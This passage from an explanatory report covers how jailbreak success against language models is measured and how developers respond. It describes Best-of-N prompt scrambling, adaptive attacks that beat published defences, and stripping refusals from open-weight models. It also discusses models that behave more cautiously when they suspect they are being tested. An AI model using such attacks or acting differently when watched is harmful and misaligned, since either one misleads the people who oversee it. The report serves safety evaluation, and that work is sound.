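A judge's errors can also make equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed on two models exactly half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs from the first model and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. In practice, two judges frequently mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for a harmful answer,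 an error they rarely made with other models. Attacks that use gibberish may also cause a model to produce odd replies that a judge then flags. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack.

A judge model that samples its output at random can give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, asked for ten verdicts and counted an attack as successful only if all ten were "harmful". Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict; the rate for PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. When the researchers turned off the judge's randomness, the drop disappeared. They used only ten harmful requests, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

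The stricter rate is not necessarily more accurate. If a judge recognises a given harmful reply as harmful 95% of the time, it does so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. A judge without randomness always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but it may be wrong.

Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, because judge models, including the one in HarmBench, can be manipulated in the same kinds of ways as the models they assess.

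### Counting attempts

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over 100 attempts.

If all *N* attempts fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, if all 300 attempts fail, the rate could be as high as about 1%.

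Chouldechova and colleagues found that a prominent comparison of two attack methods allowed one far more attempts than the other. A research group had reported that its new method succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, a gradient search method. The new method sampled 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising, while GCG got a single reply. If each reply had only a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better.

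To test repetition by itself, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, but the result suggests that much of the success of some elaborate jailbreaks comes from the number of tries.

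Angell and colleagues repeated 313 StrongREJECT requests up to 10,000 times each, again without a jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful reply when each model gave its single most predictable answer, and the share that got at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random samples.

| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
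| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe after one reply to each request, but not after 10,000. However, false alarms also add up over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, independently each time, would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of the requests whose 10,000 replies were all harmless. Tests with many attempts therefore need a much more accurate judge, or people to check the replies it flags.

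### Best-of-N sampling

Hughes and colleagues' Best-of-N method makes small random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters or changing capitalisation, and sends up to *N* versions until one gets a harmful reply. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or use failed attempts to choose later versions. In tests on 159 HarmBench requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once. With Best-of-N, the rate was 41% after 100 versions and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% within the first 100 versions, which cost $9, and 89% after 10,000.

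The researchers found that success grew in a fairly regular way, close to a power law:

−log(success rate) = *aN*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the attack. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left side falls from 0.89 (−log 0.41, using natural logarithms) to 0.25 (−log 0.78), or 28% of its value, when *N* grows a hundredfold. It should then fall to about 53% of its value for each tenfold increase, which gives success rates of about 62% at 1,000 versions and 88% at 100,000. Under this law, each tenfold increase in *N* adds less to the success rate than the one before, but the rate keeps rising.

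Such a law lets testers estimate the success of a large attack from a smaller one. When Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 text attempts, their forecasts of the success rate at 10,000 were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and tended to be too low for the most vulnerable models. Judge errors also distorted some of the curves. The program stopped attempting a request once the judge flagged a reply, so if a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure even though more attempts might have succeeded. This made the success rate appear to reach a limit for some models.

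The curve's shape depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. Consider three sets of 100 requests, each with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every request has a 1% chance, about 63 should succeed within 100 independent attempts. If half have a 2% chance and the others none, about 43 should succeed. If one request always works and the others never do, only one will succeed, however often the attacker tries. A test with a single attempt per request can't distinguish these cases.

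*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the share of requests that still fail is then proportional to *N*^(−*α*), where *α* (not the true success rate here) is small when many requests have a chance of success close to zero. If an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, the share still failing after 1,000 should be 40% × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 16%. Such forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

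The same variation can reverse a ranking of attacks. When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often than a trained attacker on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth.

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that success doesn't follow a true power law, because the exponent gradually changes as attempts accumulate. In Biroli's model, very resistant requests are rarer than a beta distribution implies, so an attack with many attempts eventually succeeds more often than a fixed exponent predicts. That would fit the results of Hughes and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. Biroli also explains why other researchers had seen failures start to fall exponentially. A test set contains a limited number of requests, and once most have succeeded, the curve depends on the few hardest ones. The evidence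 comes from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added noise to the model's numerical representation of a prompt instead of changing the text. It is still uncertain which curve best fits frontier models.

All these forecasts also assume that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) explains that this variation must come from random changes to the prompt or from randomness in the target or its defences. If a program sends the same prompt 100 times to a model that always gives the same reply, it has in effect made one attempt. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct replies to each request as a share of the number of attempts.

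### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may test a model on thousands of prompts and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly look safe if a tester tries it once, but that probability still indicates how close the model is to failing.

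The forecast uses the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare each score is. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. Extending the line gives *Q*(*n*) for larger *n*. In effect, the method assumes that −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in *n*.

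For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ probability of eliciting a harmful output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third twice more, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have at least 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. The developer can therefore predict that some prompts will elicit harmful outputs fairly often before finding one.

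Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the probability of a harmful output from the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability. Across all the test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The lower rate is encouraging for safety, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

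In most of the experiments, however, the researchers defined a failure as the model producing one specific sentence, because they could calculate its probability with little computation. In a smaller test, they sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would have a probability above 50% of eliciting that term. The predictions also depend on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the testers, so they don't cover an attacker who changes tactics in response to the model.

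In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show how the forecast can be wrong even without such an attacker. If one prompt in a hundred million is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, so the line will describe only the ordinary prompts. Ten billion prompts from users, however, will include about a hundred of the dangerous ones. The researchers tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

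Their remedy is to train the model so that its rare failures follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game in which a model must keep a password secret and a grid world with traps. The training allowed only changes that would lower a prompt's risk score, so that it could not improve the forecast by making the model riskier.

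Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a very small probability of a harmful reply to a single prompt. They make an unsafe version of the target by adjusting its internal activity, sample replies from it, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version writes a certain reply with a probability of 20% and the original with 0.02%, the reply counts as one thousandth of a success. With this method, known as importance sampling, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the estimate applies only to the exact prompt. Harmless rewording sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

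### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker reports the chance that a single attempt will successfully jailbreak a model, which it calls a break. Its tests for chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and include single-message attacks and longer conversations. The table gives the results for two models from November 2026 and the chance of at least one break in ten attempts that they would imply if the attempts were independent.

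| Model and test | One attempt | Ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% |

Gray Swan runs the same benchmark on each model, so the first column allows a better comparison than rates from separate studies. The second column is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% came from a few attacks that always work and many that never do, repeating each attack ten times would leave the rate at 1.4%. But a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. The developer might also close the attacker's account before the tenth attempt.

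Success also depends on the attacker. In one set of contest results on the tracker, participants broke the models in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded even once. The average success rate across all participants is therefore a poor measure of what the best of them could do.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many tests of defences replay a fixed collection of attacks that worked on earlier models. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but a developer may have trained the defence on the same attacks or similar ones. *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues' study of 12 published defences, shows how misleading the results can be. Against two defences that add instructions to the prompt, fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while attacks adapted to the defences had rates above 95%. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection,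 the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four filters, and 71% of the time against the fourth.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Against one defence that relies on a hidden check, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the check and 95% with full knowledge of it. The human contestants succeeded even with limited information and feedback.

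These rates can't be compared between defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. They also deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and sometimes feedback such as a filter's confidence score. They were testing whether a defence could fail, so the results don't measure how much effort a real attacker would need. A defence that makes an attack much harder to carry out may still be worthwhile, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

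Other measures are meant to capture effort directly, such as FAR.AI's estimated cost of a jailbreak or the time UK AISI's experts take to find one. CSET suggests measuring how much testers must change a prompt to get past the safeguards of different versions of a model. It also suggests testing a version without safeguards alongside the protected one to show how much of the resistance comes from the safeguards.

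### Models that suspect a test

A success rate measured in a test also applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A capable model may notice signs of a test, such as an implausible scenario or a familiar benchmark question, and some models write in their reasoning that they suspect one. If suspicion makes a model more cautious, the test will understate the risk. For example, a model might give harmful help to 1% of attackers when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test conversations but only 10% of real ones, testers will measure a success rate of 1.8%, while real attackers will succeed 4.6% of the time.

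A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also raise the measured success rate, since the model may comply because it believes that nothing real is at stake. This may partly explain why the simulation template did so well in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Testers therefore can't correct for suspicion by raising every measured rate.

More realistic tests should reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past user prompts or small trial releases, which would give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented scenarios do. Testers can also compare success rates between conversations where the model's output mentions a possible test and those where it doesn't. But a model may detect a test without mentioning it, and the conversations where it mentions one may differ in other ways, such as containing cruder attacks.

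## What developers do with the findings

A success rate summarises many attacks, but developers fix weaknesses one finding at a time. They reproduce a reported jailbreak, judge how serious it is, choose and test a fix, then decide whether customers can keep using the model. In June 2026 Anthropic took all these steps within three weeks, largely in public.

### One finding from report to re-release

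Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Within days, researchers at Amazon had got past its safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

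Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards block as a precaution. It still trained a new classifier, a small model that detects and blocks risky exchanges. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

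In a less flattering account, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) writes that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that the severity of the finding remains contested. Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models was a sensible way to judge the danger, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report.

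Reproducing a finding also shows which safeguard failed. When a researcher claimed another jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model to continue after it had refused. The company's strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, and getting past a refusal doesn't disable them.

Outsiders often have nowhere to report a finding. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* criticizes most developers for excluding jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Anthropic opened a program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the suspension. The program pays nothing, but researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

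### Rating severity

Security teams rate software flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Jailbreaks had no equivalent when Anthropic and the government had to judge Amazon's finding. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), on which each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

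- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many kinds of target or task does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. A finding with no capability gain is always CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same output today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

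This rule stops a developer from treating every forbidden output as an emergency, but it also gives the most weight to the score that is easiest to dispute. If the developer decides that weaker models could have done the same, the rating is zero and the ban on lowering the level has no effect. The rating would be more credible if an outside team repeated the comparison.

Other companies have since taken up the idea. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use.

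### Choosing a fix

Developers have four main ways to respond to a jailbreak, and they usually combine them.

| Fix | What it changes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the attacks found | The model's tendency to refuse | A new round of training and testing, and refusals of harmless requests that look similar |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Which requests and responses get through | Computation on every exchange, and wrongly blocked requests |
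| Account monitoring | What happens to users after suspicious conversations | Stored conversations, and harm that occurs before anyone notices |
| Restricted access | Who can use the model | Delay for legitimate users, and exclusion of those who don't qualify |

Of the four measures, only further training changes the model itself, so testers have to check that it hasn't made the model's other behaviour worse. A filter is quicker to replace. Its operator must decide how suspicious an exchange has to be before the filter blocks it, and a lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

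Monitoring can use slower and more powerful tools because nobody is waiting for a response. Anthropic's safeguards plan combines real-time filters with stronger classifiers that search past conversations for jailbreak attempts, which requires the company to keep those conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic retains all traffic to the two models for 30 days, which business customers with confidential data may not want.

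Restricted access suits work that can be routine or dangerous depending on who does it. Fable 5's filters are meant to block penetration testing and exploit writing, although security professionals do both every day. The filters can't determine from the text whether a user has permission to attack a system. Anthropic plans to keep blocking such work in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to trustworthy users.

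Patching a single prompt rarely solves the problem, because the prompt is only one example of a weakness and a reworded version may still work, as the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues showed. A patch can also be too broad, as Anthropic's early training against role play was. A better fix uses many variants of the attack, along with harmless requests that resemble them, so that the model or filter learns to tell the two apart.

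### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented filters apply this idea on a large scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) begins with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that describe permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict help with purifying controlled chemicals.

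A language model without refusal training then writes requests and responses for every category. Programs translate and reword these examples and add known jailbreak techniques, and an automated red team writes further attacks. The researchers train two classifiers on the results and on ordinary harmless text. One checks the user's request, and the other reads the response as the protected model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete response is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response. To cover a new danger, developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

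Anthropic tested a prototype classifier by inviting 405 people, including experienced red teamers, to look for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with a similar level of detail to that model's. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from an error in how Anthropic had deployed the classifier, so testers need to attack the deployed system as well as the classifier itself.

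The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks it had not seen in training. It refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers raised the share of refused requests in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human testing were on the prototype, not on this version with fewer unnecessary refusals.

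In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 messages. Four participants or teams got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The invited testers had not found a universal jailbreak, but the public challenge showed that the approach could be broken, although it took a large, motivated group several days.

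### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic attacked the older design again, found more weaknesses and changed it. The new "exchange classifier" judges the response together with the conversation that produced it. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair of filters, so Anthropic added a lighter classifier in front of it. The lighter classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% to the exchange classifier. If the exchange classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the lighter one uses a third of a unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units per exchange. The lighter classifier can flag exchanges on weak evidence because the exchange classifier makes the final decision.

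Paid testers attacked each system with eight questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's for more than five questions.

| System | Messages from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
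| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The newer systems did better, though the numbers are small. Even if the exchange classifier were as weak as the older filters, testers would find two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in it about a quarter of the time. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak also suggests an improvement. Testers found four universal jailbreaks against the older filters, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

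Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another, both of kinds that had worked on the older filters. An attacker who gets past the filter may receive worse help, but the difference between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

The final version saves computation by reusing numbers that the protected model has already calculated. A "linear probe" takes the model's internal activations *ψ* at each token and computes

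score = *σ*(*w* · *ψ* + *b*)

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and *σ* converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the values before this conversion over several neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't make an entire response look harmful. The probe checks all traffic, and a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier to examine suspicious exchanges.

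This system costs less than a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier. If the older filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as in the earlier study, the new system would add about 1%. In a trial, it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Even that low rate affects many innocent users. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, ten million conversations would include 100 attacks, but the filter would flag about 5,000 conversations, at least 98% of them harmless.

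In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the final version that got all eight answers in about as much detail as an unprotected model gives. The paid testers had not found such an attack on the two-stage version either, but experts outside the bounty program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result is therefore good evidence that the final version resists attackers like the paid testers, but weaker evidence that it resists a well-equipped specialist.

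Developers also use findings to loosen a filter. Fable 5's first biology filter blocked so much legitimate work that Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution, describing harmless uses in detail and consulting experts inside and outside the company. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. The change cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, August 2026), but work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained off limits.

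### From findings to release decisions

Large developers publish safety frameworks that are meant to connect test results with release decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how these frameworks usually work. The developer names a serious risk and sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a major cyberattack. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold and could enable serious harm, the developer must add safeguards before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such thresholds in nine companies' policies.

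Experts who red team an unprotected model can show that it has reached a capability threshold. Attacks on the protected version can show whether its safeguards are good enough. A single harmful answer that gets past the safeguards need not stop a release. Anthropic's plan is most concerned with universal jailbreaks.

A developer that finds its safeguards too weak can delay the release or limit who gets the model. Anthropic did both with its first Mythos-class model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company initially judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient and gave only a handful of organisations access. It released Fable 5 to the public less than three months later.

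Anthropic can now respond to red-team findings differently for different users of the same model. On November 9, 2026, it released one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programs. If red teamers find a new cyber jailbreak of Fable, Anthropic can tighten Fable's filter without taking the same ability away from approved defenders. It has to reconsider both products if they find that the underlying model is more dangerous than expected.

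The frameworks leave developers a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve of them and found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so one company's lower standard could give others a reason to lower theirs. Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. Such changes may be justified, but outsiders need to know which version of the thresholds applied to a release to judge it.

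### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, filters, monitoring and restricted access no longer protect it. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can remove it by training the model further on examples of complying with harmful requests, and then they don't need a jailbreak.

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the weights after release. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone when the export controls took effect, then restored access with a new filter. An open-weight developer could remove the download page, but existing copies would keep working, and an attacker would have no reason to install the repaired version.

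Developers need different tests before publishing a model's weights than before offering it as a hosted service. The red team should attack the model without outer filters and after further training has removed its refusals, since anyone with the weights can remove both. If the model can still give dangerous help, better refusal training won't solve the problem. The developer can keep the weights private, publish a less capable model, or train a new one without the dangerous material. Publishing weights also helps safety research, because outsiders can then run white-box tests that a closed model doesn't allow.

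Attackers can also choose whichever model is easiest to misuse. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore proposes a minimum standard made up of defences that developers already use in their products. However, a downloaded model would lack any defences that run outside the model itself. Open-weight releases also affect how developers rate jailbreaks of closed models. Once anyone can download a model that finds a certain kind of software flaw, a jailbreak that makes Fable find the same kind gives attackers little they didn't already have, so it gets a lower rating on Anthropic's scale.

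## How results are published

Developers publish most of their red-team results in system cards, which some call model cards or safety reports. Laws now require some of this reporting, but developers still decide much of what goes into it. Recent cards are long (Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has more than 90 pages), but length matters less than whether readers can tell who attacked the model, under what conditions, and what happened afterwards.

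### What a useful report contains

Take the tutoring chatbot that must not reveal the answers to next month's exam. A useful report of a red-team exercise on it could include these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 2.1, tested from 3 to 14 March |
| Safeguards switched on | Refusal training and an output filter, but no account closure |
| Threat model | A group that wants the whole answer key and has software for sending many requests |
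| Testers | Eight outside security specialists and four teachers |
| Effort | 240 hours and 6,000 attempts, covering 50 exam questions |
| Judge | A model, with teachers checking every reply it flagged and 300 that it didn't |
| Findings | Nine successful attempts on three questions, using two techniques |
| Fix | More training for the filter, on 400 variants of the two techniques |
| Retest | One technique stopped working, the other worked in 1 of 200 attempts, and refusals of harmless questions rose from 1% to 2% |
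| Withheld | The wording of the attacks, which an outside reviewer has seen |

The entries are much less informative on their own. Nine successes in 6,000 attempts is a rate of 0.15%, but the testers obtained answers to 6% of the exam. A reader who didn't know that account closure was off might wrongly assume that the attackers had got past it. Without the retest, the reader would have to rely on the company's claim that the fix worked.

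Hours and attempts also measure different things. According to SC Media, testers in the public bug bounty that Anthropic described in its card for Claude Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one. They averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably automated or minor variations. The hours are a better guide to how much thought went into the search, and testers spent several times as long attacking Anthropic's first prototype classifier. The jailbreak of Fable 5 that Amazon's researchers found doesn't contradict the bounty's result, which was mainly about universal jailbreaks.

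For the same model, Anthropic reported an automated test in which the attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again when the safeguards blocked it. The attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, against a baseline of 56.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also warned that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic tasks in its production system. Without that warning, a reader could easily overestimate how dangerous the successful attacks were, or assume that the test had covered serious attacks.

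### Three current documents

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) dates from October. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents in detail, covered Anthropic's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

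| Developer | What the document gives | One reported result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests of biological and cyber risks, safeguards and prompt injection, with sections on testing by METR and UK AISI | 13 of 16 participants in one biology exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model | A clear statement of what result would have crossed the next biology threshold |
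| OpenAI | A change log, threat models, capability tests, safeguards and jailbreak tests | Jailbreak resistance got worse, so OpenAI changed when the two models refuse high-risk requests | In the card's overview, the size of the decline and of the recovery |
| Google | Threat models and outside testing for each kind of misuse, and a method for rating jailbreaks | No significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development | A section on jailbreak tests for harmful manipulation, which the report treats as a misuse risk |

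Anthropic's biology result came from an exercise with specialists, not from attacks on safeguards, but the card includes much of what a reader needs to interpret it. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The card also describes the model's faults, such as citing research of little relevance and overestimating how new its ideas were. Both time estimates rely on guesses about working without the model, and a control group could measure that time more directly.

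Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the next biology threshold but asked what score would have shown that it had. Leaving this unstated is a serious omission, because a developer that doesn't decide in advance what would count as too dangerous can judge each slightly higher score acceptable.

OpenAI's latest results show why a report has to name the exact version. In September, after repeating jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and running new automated attacks, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Eleven weeks later, it reported in the GPT-6.2 card that jailbreak resistance had declined. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting this plainly and noted that the company's changes had only partly solved the problem. The decline matters because OpenAI judged that both GPT-6.2 models had reached its Critical threshold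 for cybersecurity, so an attacker who gets past the safeguards could gain a great deal.

A complete retest covers harmless requests as well as unsafe ones. OpenAI reported on both for GPT-6 Astra in a short public overview that accompanies the full card. It found that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The test requests came from real use and from human red teaming.

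Google's report separates "coverage evaluations" of its safeguards from tests of how well they resist attack. The distinction is useful because a filter may catch plain questions about a dangerous subject and still miss disguised ones. The coverage evaluations include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the section on resistance to jailbreaks covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm. Google may have had good reasons to leave out the other risks, such as judging them to be low, but a report should explain which risks the red team left out and why.

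Readers also need to know where a threat model came from. In an earlier report, on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said it used public literature, case studies, surveys of experts and its staff's judgement to identify how the model might help someone cause severe harm. It called its estimates of that harm highly uncertain because there is little historical data. Such a warning helps readers avoid treating the threat model as a forecast.

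System cards can contain mistakes. Anthropic added a dated list of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. One correction replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several figures. The wrong label could lead readers to credit one product with the other's results. A list of corrections lets readers see what a card contained when the developer released the model.

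### The 2024 survey of red-teaming practice

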